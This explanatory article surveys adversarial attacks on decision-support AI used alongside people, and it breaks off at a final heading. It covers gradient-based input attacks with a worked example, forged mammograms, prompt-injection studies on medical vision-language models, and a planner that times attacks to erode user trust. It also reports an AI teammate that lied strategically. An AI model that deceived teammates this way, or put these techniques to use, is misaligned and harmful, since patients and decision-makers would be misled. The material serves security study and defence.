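# Adversarial attacks on decision-support AI in human–machine teams

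## Decision-support AI in a team, and the points where an adversary can enter

A decision-support system is software that recommends or checks a decision, while a person makes the final choice. Doctors use these systems to diagnose patients, judges use them to set bail, and banks use them to sort loan applications. The advice usually comes from a learned model, which is a program that developers fit to data instead of writing its rules by hand. The people and the software form a human–machine team, which is one or more people and one or more AI systems that share a task and each contribute to the decision.

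An adversarial attack on a human–machine team is a deliberate attempt to make it decide badly. Most research on attacks against AI is only about whether someone can make the model produce a wrong output. In a team, a person decides how to use that output and may catch the error, which is why policymakers so often want a human there. But an attacker can also mislead the person by making bad advice look good or good advice look unreliable.

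### The decision loop

The model takes an input, such as a scan, a case file or a camera image, and produces a recommendation, often with an explanation. The person weighs this against their own judgement and decides. In many settings, the person then learns the outcome and comes to think slightly better or worse of the model before the next case.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, reduce the human step to a choice between adhering to the recommendation and overriding it. With two possible answers, the final decision is right if the person adheres to correct advice or overrides wrong advice, and wrong otherwise. The paper focuses on settings where the person sees the recommendation straight away, because many real decisions involve no independent human answer beforehand. By contrast, in 20 of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis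 (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, participants first answered alone so that researchers could see whether the advice changed anything. Twenty of the 22 also recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven only simulated the AI. The findings below on how people treat advice therefore come largely from non-experts in a somewhat artificial arrangement.

An explanation can change a decision even when it adds no meaningful new information. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), such explanations can raise trust, and with it the risk of relying too heavily on the system. Style is part of the reason. A system that talks like a pilot can earn some of the trust people give to pilots, whatever the content of its explanation.

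### Trust, reliance and influence

Trust is the user's belief that the model's advice is good, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is how often the user's final decision follows the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A nurse short of time may follow a recommendation she doubts, and a confident specialist may ignore a system he rates highly. An attack can therefore change users' behaviour without changing their questionnaire answers, or the reverse.

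*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two simple, common measures of reliance. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed their answer to match the system's. The agreement fraction is easy to misread because it includes decisions that would have matched without advice. If a question has two possible answers, the person is right 70% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree in 66% of cases (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) before the person sees any advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by defining the reliance level as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from their own.

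Describing a team of more than two members also requires a measure of influence, the share of weight a member gives to another member's answer. Influence varies by degree, unlike reliance, which is either yes or no for a single decision. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), teams of three people and one AI assistant answered trivia questions, and each person divided "influence points" among the four members. These weights form a table *A* with one row per person and one column per member, in which each row sums to 1. The team's score is the total weight given to members who answered correctly, or **1**ᵀ*Ap*, where *p* is a list with 1 for each correct member and 0 for the others. If only the AI is right, and the three people gave it 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the team scores 0.9 out of a possible 3.

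### What an attack does to the team's accuracy

Let *h* be the person's accuracy when working alone, *m* the model's accuracy, and *r* the share of cases in which the person takes the model's answer. Then

team accuracy = *rm* + (1 − *r*)*h*.

With *h* = 0.7 throughout, four situations look like this:

| Situation | *m* | *r* | Team accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
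| Attacker corrupts the advice | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Attacker destroys reliance | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

Corrupting the advice lowers the team's performance by 24 percentage points, leaving it worse than the person working alone. Destroying the person's reliance on the model lowers it by 12 points, and the team still does slightly better than the person would alone. The formula is a weighted average, so its result always lies between *h* and *m*. An attacker who corrupts the advice can push *m* below *h*, which pulls the team below *h* too. An attacker who only reduces reliance cannot do this as long as the model is better than the person.

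In the last row, where the advice has turned bad, distrust raises accuracy from 0.62 to 0.68. Whether relying less on the model harms or protects the user therefore depends on whether its advice is still good, and often the user can't tell.

All of this assumes that reliance does not depend on who is right, so the person follows the model in a random 80% of cases. Real people choose when to follow it, sometimes well and sometimes badly. If errors are again independent, only the model is right in 27% of cases and only the person is right in 7%. Someone who still follows the model 80% of the time reaches 97% accuracy if they keep their own answer whenever only they are right, but 70% if they keep it only when the model alone is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which model accuracy and reliance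 are both 66.7% and the team's accuracy can fall anywhere between 33.3% and 100%.

Guo and colleagues accordingly split the team's loss into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from failing to tell when the model is more likely to be right and when the person is. In the unattacked team above, a person who cannot tell good advice from bad should follow the model more, because the model alone would score 0.90 and the team scores 0.86. Without the split, researchers could wrongly conclude that the person relies on the model too much, because 8 of the team's 14 errors in every hundred decisions come from following wrong advice.

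The split also matters for security, because an attacker might lower the team's accuracy from 0.86 towards 0.70 by changing which advice people accept, while leaving the model's accuracy at 0.9 and the reliance rate at 80%. Anyone who monitored only those two averages would not notice the drop.

### Entry points and aims

There are five places where an adversary can get into the loop.

- The input. The attacker alters the image, text or record that the model reads, so that the model gives a wrong output. An input altered on purpose in this way is an adversarial input.
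- The model. The attacker tampers with its training data or with the program itself, or gains control over when it makes mistakes.
- The explanation. *When AI Persuades* (2026) concerns an attacker who touches neither the model nor its prediction and changes only how the explanation frames the advice.
- A teammate. A hostile teammate is a human or AI member who works to make the team fail while appearing to help, like the lying assistant that Musaffar and colleagues placed in their trivia teams.
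- A human informant. Models often depend on facts that people supply, such as a loan applicant's answers or a patient's account of symptoms, and those people may have reasons to shape what they supply.

At any of these points, an attacker can try to make people either follow bad advice or reject good advice. Researchers studying unattacked systems call these results over-reliance and under-reliance. In its user studies, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures both only in cases where the user at first disagreed with the AI. Over-reliance is the fraction of cases with wrong advice in which the user switches to it. Under-reliance is the fraction of cases with correct advice in which the user does not switch. An evaluation of an attack needs both numbers, because a single average can hide an attack that raises acceptance of wrong advice and lowers acceptance of correct advice by similar amounts.

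An attacker who wants people to abandon a good model benefits when they notice its errors, whereas one who wants them to act on bad advice has to keep the errors plausible and probably rare, since each error they notice makes them less likely to accept the next.

### Two terms with several meanings

"Adversarial" most often describes an attack. Machine-learning engineers also use it for a training method in which they generate altered inputs like an attacker's and train the model on them, so that it learns to resist. In courtrooms and debates, an adversary is a constructive opponent who tests a position to find its weak points. Bi-directional adversarial explainability is adversarial in this last sense, because an intermediary program challenges the expert's decision and lets the expert challenge the model's. Its designers built it to counter bias, over-reliance and the loss of expertise.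 None of their studies included an attacker, and the word "adversarial" in its name is not evidence that it stops attacks.

The phrase "exploiting a learned model" is just as ambiguous. A loan applicant who works out which answers raise her score is exploiting the team's model. The assistant in the trivia experiment decided when to lie by using a learned model of the people in its team, which predicted how much weight they would give each member after a run of right and wrong answers. Retraining the team's model could help against the applicant but would not affect the assistant's predictions of human behaviour.

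### The case against analysing the model alone

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that security analysis can overstate or understate the risk when it leaves out the human. It overstates the damage where people intervene. If a tampered sign makes a car read "stop" as a speed limit, the driver may never see the tampering but may well notice the car accelerating and brake. Model-only analysis also misses attacks that unfold over time, which tests that score each input separately cannot detect. After a run of good answers, people relax their checks and let through an error they would have caught on the first day.

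In one analysis of attack timing, a person carries a running reliance score from task to task. After each task, the new score is *α* times the old one plus (1 − *α*) times a fresh assessment. The person accepts the model's answer when the score is above a threshold and uses their own when it is below. The attacker chooses which of *n* tasks to attack. Let *e*ₐ be the error rate on an attacked task, *e*ₘ the model's ordinary error rate and *e*ₕ the person's error rate. An attack on the first task makes the person stop relying on the model, and if they never resume, the average error is (*e*ₐ + (*n* − 1)*e*ₕ)/*n*. If the attacker waits until the last task, the person relies on the model until then, and the average error is (*e*ₐ + (*n* − 1)*e*ₘ)/*n*.

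The better time to attack thus depends only on whether the people or the model make more mistakes. Fan and colleagues set human accuracy at 0.9 and model accuracy at 0.8. Over ten tasks, with an attack that always causes an error, attacking on the first task gives an average error of 0.19, and attacking on the last gives 0.28. With the accuracies from the worked example, 0.7 for the person and 0.9 for the model, the early attack does more harm, with an average error of 0.37 against 0.19 for the late one. When the model is more accurate than the person, an early attack is worse because the team loses good advice for the remaining nine tasks.

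They also simulated ten tasks with zero to ten attacks. Two attacks did the most damage, and further ones gained the attacker nothing or even backfired, because the simulated person stopped relying on the model. The best placement was the first task and the last, with correct answers in between to win reliance back. I would not rely on the figure of two, because no people took part, the researchers assumed that the human's and the model's errors were independent, and the rule for updating reliance is their own simplification. The simulation also puts 0.8 of the weight on history, which conflicts with the derivation's assumption that people weigh the latest outcome most heavily. The more general claim, that the harm from an attack depends on reliance and that attacks change reliance, needs much less support from the simulation.

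Fan and colleagues support their claim of neglect with a literature count. They started with 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's list of adversarial-example research. A search for 15 words such as "human", "trust" and "behavior" narrowed these to 5,719. They then used a computer to compare each abstract with descriptions of six human-related topics, and checked the matches by hand. Nine papers remained, about 0.1% of the original total. Four dealt with trust in AI systems, three with ethical and social implications, and two with human perception of the altered inputs. None fell under impact on decision-making or human-in-the-loop analysis, the topics closest to a team's decisions.

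The count comes from a list of papers on adversarial examples, which Carlini (2018) treats as the sub-field of evasion attacks, where someone alters the input to a finished model. The list draws on the preprint server arXiv and, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, stopped updating in September 2025 with 13,697 entries. Fan and colleagues probably took their copy well before that, since it holds only 646 papers for 2025 against 2,717 for 2024. Their figure is good evidence that specialists in altered inputs have rarely studied the people who receive the output. It is weaker evidence about attacks on human–machine teams in general, because an AI teammate can lie without any altered input, and a paper about that might not appear on the list.

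## Altered inputs that make the model advise wrongly

An adversarial input might contain a faint pattern across a whole scan, a tumour added to an image of a healthy breast, or a line of text in the corner of a surgical video. Some alterations require mathematics and detailed knowledge of the model, while others require only access to a file. They also differ in what a person sees in the same input, which largely determines whether having a person on the team helps.

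### Computing an adversarial input

The attacker wants to change the output while keeping the input almost the same. Let *x* be the original input, *y* the correct answer and *J* the model's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from *y*. The attacker looks for the alteration *δ* that makes *J*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) as large as possible while keeping every entry of *δ* between −*ε* and *ε*. For an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, *ε* = 0.01 means that no pixel may become lighter or darker by more than 1% of the full range. This bound is only a rough proxy for whether people will notice the alteration, because they spot a small change on a plain background more easily than a larger one in a busy area.

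The usual way to find *δ* is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced as an attack. It works like this:

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each entry, this gives how fast the loss would rise if that entry rose slightly.
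3. Move every entry by a small step *α* in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If an entry is now more than *ε* from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, *x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*J*(*x*ₜ, *y*))).

For example, a linear classifier might advise whether to refer a patient based on three measurements scaled from 0 to 1. Its score is 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5*x*₃ − 0.6, and it advises referral when the score is above 0. A patient who needs referral has measurements of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, which give a score of 0.30. The attacker sets *ε* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.04. To raise the loss for this patient, the attacker has to lower the score, so they decrease *x*₁ and *x*₃ and increase *x*₂.

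| Step | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 3, before projection | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| 3, after projection | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

The advice is now "do not refer". The score can fall by at most *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, so the attack works on any patient whose score lies between 0 and 0.35. Images are so exposed because their many pixels make this sum large. If a linear model reads 65,536 pixels with an average absolute weight of 0.01, changing each pixel by just 0.001 can lower its score by 0.66.

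On a linear model, a single step of size *ε*, known as the fast gradient sign method, would have reached the same point. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so many short steps usually find a more damaging input than one long step, and random starting points make the search less likely to get stuck. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark for testing defences. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it the strongest attack available to someone who knows the whole model, but adds that few people are looking for stronger ones.

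### What the attacker has to know

Computing the gradient requires the model's structure and weights. An attacker with only query access, who can submit inputs and see outputs, has to estimate it. In the example above, raising *x*₁ by 0.01 lifts the score from 0.30 to 0.32, so the slope is 2. Estimating all three slopes takes four queries, including one for the original input. For an image of 65,536 pixels, the same procedure takes 65,537 queries per step. An attacker can use fewer queries by changing blocks of pixels together, but the activity may still be visible if the system logs requests. The search is even slower if the system returns only the advice and no score.

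An attacker can also build a similar model, compute the alteration on that one, and hope that it works on the target. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that its best models resisted attackers who lacked the models' gradients considerably better than the strongest attackers who had them. Results from attackers with full knowledge of the model are therefore close to a worst case for a hospital or bank that keeps its model private, but realistic for one that uses a model whose weights anyone can download.

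### An attack on a simulated commander

Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, gave the attacker full knowledge. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from rewards, to train software agents to command an army in the strategy game StarCraft II. They used two maps modelled on US Army scenarios. The agent's Blue force attacks across a dry riverbed on one map and defends a base on the other. The agent is rewarded mainly with ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and minus ten for each of its own lost. At each step it reads a 256 × 256 image of the map and 287 other numbers, then tells each group of units either to do nothing or to attack one of nine areas.

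The attacker intercepts these observations and alters them before they reach the agent, as an enemy might by compromising battlefield sensors. Because nobody knows the correct order at a given moment, the researchers treated the agent's own preferred order as correct and computed the change that would push the agent away from it. They used the fast gradient sign method because it takes less computation than projected gradient descent.

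In most cases the median reward fell steeply even at *ε* = 0.05 and 0.08, though results varied widely between games. At *ε* = 0.1, which the researchers judged the best compromise between damage and stealth, Blue's aircraft, which were critical to winning, ended the riverbed scenario with 2% of their health, while Red's kept 77%. Nearly all of the damage came from small changes to the map image rather than to the other numerical inputs.

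One agent, trained with a different algorithm, barely reacted to the attack. Dabholkar and colleagues suspected that it was badly trained, so they stopped training one of the other agents early, at a similar level of reward, and it also resisted the attack. Both agents gave much the same orders whatever small changes the attacker made to the input. This kind of robustness is not very useful, because both agents also earned much less reward when nobody attacked them.

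The paper is motivated by the idea of an AI assistant that recommends plans to a commander, but no person took part in these games. A staff officer would probably have found some of the resulting orders odd, such as those that moved troops back and forth around one spot. But in the defensive scenario, the attack made Blue retreat from the advancing enemy, which a human could easily mistake for caution. Dabholkar and colleagues call for adversarial training and ways to detect altered inputs.

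### Radiologists and forged mammograms

The evidence on what people notice is better in medicine. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women to build a model for detecting breast cancer. They also trained image generators to add cancerous tissue to healthy mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones.

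Altering the 363 test images that the model had classified correctly reversed its answer in 251 of them (69.1%). Removing a cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases (95.5%) and inserting one in 209 of 319 (65.5%). Calling the model "fooled" is slightly misleading, because a model that finds no cancer in a picture after someone has erased it is reading the picture correctly. Making the model more resistant to noise would not help because, unlike projected gradient descent, these alterations do not exploit a flaw in how it reads an image.

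Five specialists in breast imaging then judged whether images were real or fake. They first looked at 100 images they knew to be real, then at 100 more without being told that these were also real. Next, they judged 436 images, about half of them fake. They then trained on 100 examples that showed the original, the forgery and the difference between them side by side, and judged 440 new images.

| Reader's experience | Fakes caught, before training | Fakes caught, after | Real images accepted, before | Real images accepted, after |
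| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |
| Average | 46% | 49% | 83% | 78% |

After training, readers on average caught three percentage points more of the fake images but wrongly doubted about five points more of the real ones, and their overall accuracy stayed at 64%. These averages give little support to Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that training showed promise. Two readers clearly improved at spotting fakes, while the least experienced got much worse. Experience didn't predict who would do well.

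Before training, the radiologists caught an average of 43% of the images from which the generator had removed a cancer. If the model and the radiologist err independently, about 54% of removed cancers would get past both (0.955 × 0.57). The true figure may be higher, because a convincing forgery is likely to mislead both. However, the estimate rests on 38 such images, and the radiologists judged only whether each image was real, without making a diagnosis or seeing the model's advice. They also knew that an image might be fake, which they would rarely have reason to suspect in a clinic.

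Forging a scan has since become much easier. Zhou's team had to train its own generators on hospital data. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used commercial image generators from OpenAI and Google, prompted with a written description of the desired disease. Four radiologists caught 45.0% of the synthetic chest X-rays and correctly accepted 92.4% of the real ones. An attacker would more likely start from a real X-ray, and when the generator altered one from a healthy person, the radiologists caught only 34.0% of the fakes. Placing a missed fake next to a real X-ray of the same disease improved detection, but the readers then knew that one of the two was fake. The experiment tested whether the images looked authentic and did not use them to attack a diagnostic model.

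### Planted instructions and false details

Decision-support systems increasingly use language models, many of which also process images. These models are vulnerable to prompt injection, which *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines as an input that the model interprets as instructions instead of data. The attacker only has to place text in something the model will process, such as a referral letter, a scan or a message in transit from the user's browser, and doesn't need gradients or access to the model's weights.

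Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested prompt injection on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides. Some attacks put the instruction in the accompanying text, and others wrote it into the image. The share of cancers missed rose from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Tiny or low-contrast lettering, which a human would easily overlook, worked about as well as plain lettering against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low contrast weakened the attack on the two Claude models.

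The researchers tried three remedies: telling the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first copy's answer, and combining the two. None helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical instruction cut the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 short video clips. The questions included whether there was bleeding and whether a sponge was still inside the patient. The attacks added a false statement to the question or overlaid one on the video.

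| Model | Accuracy without attack | False text in the question | Overlay in first frame only | Overlay throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Attackers can use these inputs to steer the model toward a chosen wrong answer, rather than only confuse it. On clips without bleeding, overlaying a false claim of bleeding cut Qwen's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.03, far below what guessing would achieve. Zhang and colleagues ran the tests in February 2026 on model versions from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer versions.

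The researchers also asked the models to judge the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before giving a verdict. The attack made these intermediate judgements less accurate too. GPT-o4-mini-high judged the flow correctly in 73% of cases without the attack and 37% with it. A surgeon who checked the model's reasoning could therefore find a description that fits the wrong verdict. The researchers suggest raising an alarm when the intermediate judgements contradict the verdict, but that would miss cases where both are wrong in the same way.

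*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on written advice to simulated patients. The attack altered the patient's message before it reached the model, in some cases adding invented research findings. Three small commercial models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. Asking the model about safety was a weak check, because the unsafe advice persisted in 69.4% of the attacked conversations when the simulated patient did so. In a smaller test, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 runs.

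No clinician took part, and almost any doctor would refuse to prescribe thalidomide in pregnancy. The milder results are more relevant to a team that includes an expert, because someone trying to get bad advice past a doctor would presumably choose advice of that kind. All 45 attempts to elicit a recommendation of red ginseng for conditions such as diabetes succeeded, and the recommendation persisted in 41.

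An attacker can also plant a false fact without any instruction. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) added invented details, such as a nonexistent laboratory test, to clinical case descriptions and counted a failure whenever the model elaborated on them. Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. A cautionary prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o did best, falling from 53% to 23%. In the group's follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 seemed to do worse than GPT-4o on several measures, so newer models are not necessarily safer.

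The false claim may also come from a member of the team. The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes tests in which a user confidently asserted a wrong reading of a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up a correct answer in 46% of these trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Posing as a senior physician worked best. *When helpfulness backfires* reports that five models complied with up to 100% of requests built on false claims about drugs, although better prompts and further training made them refuse more often. A doctor who has picked up a false detail from a record and asks the model for a second opinion may therefore get the same mistake back.

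### Which altered inputs a person can catch

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on human oversight. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that experts double-check critical decisions, and Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, which covers the invented-details study, also calls for human oversight to remain central. Zhang and colleagues, who include two members of Clusmann's team, conclude that a surgical team watching the video is not a sufficient safeguard. None of these groups tested a clinician working with a model under attack.

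A person is most likely to notice wrong advice when the alteration affects only the model. Zhou and colleagues argue that faint noise leaves a healthy breast looking healthy, so a radiologist who reads the scan herself will see that a cancer diagnosis doesn't fit. Their experiment, however, tested forged tissue rather than noise. Similarly, text planted in a surgical video does not hide blood from the surgeon. If the attacker changes only the copy sent to the model, the text won't appear on the surgeon's screen, but she can still see the patient's condition.

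This protection depends on someone making that independent judgement, but teams often want software for tasks where nobody does. A tool that looks for forgotten sponges, for example, is useful because the staff may have overlooked one. Dabholkar and colleagues expect that future battles may be too complex for a human commander to grasp, in which case the commander could not redo the analysis to check the advice.

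Forged tissue and invented facts are harder for a person to catch, because the person's own judgement starts from the same false evidence. The remedy is to check a source the attacker has not altered, such as earlier scans, a repeated blood test or the patient. Zhou and colleagues expect a patient's history to expose a scan that someone has swapped for an entirely different one. The history is less useful against an inserted tumour, because screening is meant to find cancers that were absent from the last scan.

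Asking experts to check routinely for forgeries would not work well either. Suppose one scan in a thousand is fake and radiologists perform as they did in Wang's study. Out of 100,000 scans, they would catch 45 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag about 7,600 real ones, or roughly 170 flags for each forgery found. Staff who investigated every flag would soon stop taking them seriously.

A patient whose scan shows an inserted tumour will normally have a biopsy before treatment, and the biopsy will find no cancer. But if the attack erased a real tumour, the patient goes home and may not be tested again until the next screening or the first symptoms.

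## Attacks timed to destroy the user's trust in the model

An attacker who wants a hospital's staff to give up on a good diagnostic model needs it to make mistakes they will recognise. The attacker can alter inputs in the same way as before, but now has to choose the cases carefully, because a doctor who would miss an error on a hard scan may immediately spot one on an easy scan.

In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues tested this idea on people, then built a program that decides when to attack.

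### The bird experiment

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks, sorted photographs of birds into nine categories, such as sparrow and gull. An image classifier that was right on 96% of test pictures helped them. For each picture, they answered, saw the classifier's answer and then gave a final answer.

Each person saw 26 pictures. The researchers attacked five of the first 16 and none of the last 10. The classifier was right on all of the last 10, which the researchers used to measure how much people still relied on it.

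Depending on the group, the researchers attacked either five random pictures or five on which people were likely to feel confident. They also varied the wrong answer, making the classifier name either a random wrong bird or the one that the picture least resembled according to the classifier's internal measurements. The attacks used projected gradient descent with full knowledge of the classifier.

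To predict which pictures people would classify with high confidence, the researchers first asked 179 other workers to classify 20 pictures each without help. They scored each picture by the share of workers who gave the most common answer. If 18 out of 20 people said "gull", the score was 0.9. They then trained a second classifier to predict whether a picture would score above the median, and it was right 87% of the time. The score measures agreement, so a bird that nearly everyone mistakes for the same wrong species would also score high.

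Half of the first 16 pictures were high-confidence, so a random attack placed two or three errors on them on average, while the targeted attack placed all five errors on them.

Among the 225 participants with valid data, those who had seen errors on high-confidence pictures agreed with the classifier less often in the last ten tasks than those who had seen errors on random pictures (*p* = 0.031, *η*² = 0.021). Their trust, measured by questionnaire, was only marginally lower (*p* = 0.07, *η*² = 0.015). The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to the classifier's answer after first disagreeing with it.

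Naming the least similar bird did no more damage than naming a random one. Lu and colleagues suspect that the classifier's measure of similarity differs from human judgment, so its "least likely" bird may not look especially absurd to a person.

### How strong the evidence is

The classifier was right on all of the last ten pictures, so any user who disagreed with it was wrong. The users' agreement rate on those pictures was therefore also their accuracy, and when agreement fell, accuracy fell by the same amount.

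The loss was small, though. An *η*² of 0.021 means the choice of pictures accounted for about 2% of the variation between participants, which puts the two groups' averages roughly 0.3 standard deviations apart. That is probably much smaller than the drop in reliance from 0.8 to 0.2 in the worked example at the start. The researchers also tested three main outcomes, and only one had a *p*-value below 0.05. A standard correction for three tests would lower the threshold to about 0.017, and none of the results would be significant.

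The agreement fraction did differ, but it is the weaker measure because a group that happened to know fewer of the birds would score lower even if it relied on the classifier just as much. The switch fraction avoids this problem but is based on fewer decisions per person, so the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that switching stayed the same.

The researchers attacked every group in some way, so no group saw the classifier at its normal accuracy throughout. The results can therefore show that one choice of pictures does more harm than another, but not how much five attacks reduce users' reliance on the classifier.

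They also don't show how long the damage lasts, because the ten clean tasks came straight after the attacks. Reliance recovered in the simulation by Fan and colleagues, but this follows from the updating rule they assumed, so it doesn't settle the question. Simulated users who demanded more evidence before relying on the model suffered less from attacks. The simulation's standard settings made the person more accurate than the model, so this caution did little harm. In the last ten bird tasks, the same caution would have led people to reject correct answers.

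### A program that chooses when to attack

Each attack has drawbacks for the attacker, such as the work of altering the input and the risk of exposure. Lu and colleagues therefore designed a planner that decides before each task whether an attack is worthwhile. Its core is a hidden Markov model, which describes something unobservable that moves between a small number of states. Here the hidden state is the user's trust, which the attacker has to infer from the user's actions.

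For task *t*, let *s*ₜ be 1 if the user is likely to be confident and 0 if not. Let *a*ₜ be 1 if the attacker attacks, *z*ₜ the user's trust state, and *d*ₜ 1 if the user accepts the advice. The attacker's model of the people then consists of two sets of probabilities:

- *P*(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the chance that the user moves from one trust state to another, given their confidence and whether there is an attack;
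- *P*(*d*ₜ | *z*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the chance that a user in a given trust state accepts or rejects the advice.

Users don't know that an attack is happening, but they see the answer it produces, which affects their decisions. The attacker uses expectation-maximisation to estimate both sets of probabilities from records of earlier users under attack. This method alternates between guessing the hidden states and adjusting the probabilities to fit those guesses.

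During the attack, the planner keeps a belief *b*, which gives the probability of each trust state. After every decision it updates the belief:

*b*′(*k*′) ∝ Σₖ *b*(*k*) · *P*(*k*′ | *k*, *s*, *a*) · *P*(*d* | *k*′, *s*, *a*).

Suppose the user is either trusting or distrusting, and the planner estimates an 80% chance that the user is trusting. (These numbers are invented.) The planner attacks a high-confidence picture. A trusting user stays trusting with probability 0.5, and a distrusting user becomes trusting with probability 0.1. Before the planner sees the user's decision, the chance that the user is trusting is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

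The user then rejects the advice. If trusting users reject it 60% of the time and distrusting users 90% of the time, the probability of trust falls from 0.42 to 0.42 × 0.6 / (0.42 × 0.6 + 0.58 × 0.9), or about 0.33. If the user had accepted the advice, it would have risen to about 0.74.

The planner tries to maximise the attacker's utility,

*U* = *w*ₐ*N*accept + *w*ᵣ*N*reject − *cN*attack,

where the three *N*s count accepted recommendations, rejected recommendations and attacks. The weights *w*ₐ and *w*ᵣ are the values of an acceptance and a rejection to the attacker, and *c* is the cost of an attack.

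An attack now may also change what the user does later, so the planner should ideally consider every remaining task. But each extra task multiplies the possibilities by eight, because it involves two choices for the attacker, two levels of user confidence and two possible responses. In their tests, Lu and colleagues limited the planner to the next two tasks. The attacker can see only the next picture, so the planner treats the two confidence levels as equally likely for the picture after that.

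### One decision worked through

In one test, the researchers invented one type of user who is sceptical of the advice whatever happens and another who is willing to follow it unless it is obviously wrong. The table shows the planner's choice for a single task with *w*ₐ = 0, *w*ᵣ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2. The gain from an attack is 0.5 times the fall in the acceptance rate.

| User and picture | Accepts without attack | Accepts under attack | Gain | Gain minus cost |
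| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Willing, high confidence | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| Willing, low confidence | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Sceptical, high confidence | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Sceptical, low confidence | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

At this cost, the attacker should attack only when a willing user sees a high-confidence picture.

This also shows why a planner can do better than the simple rule of attacking every high-confidence picture. The rule gains 0.15 per attack on willing users and loses 0.15 per attack on sceptical ones, so it breaks even when the two types are equally common. An attacker who can tell the types apart can keep the gain by attacking only willing users. If a user accepts unattacked advice on just two high-confidence pictures in a row, the chance that they are the willing type rises from 50% to about 84%.

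### The test on simulated users

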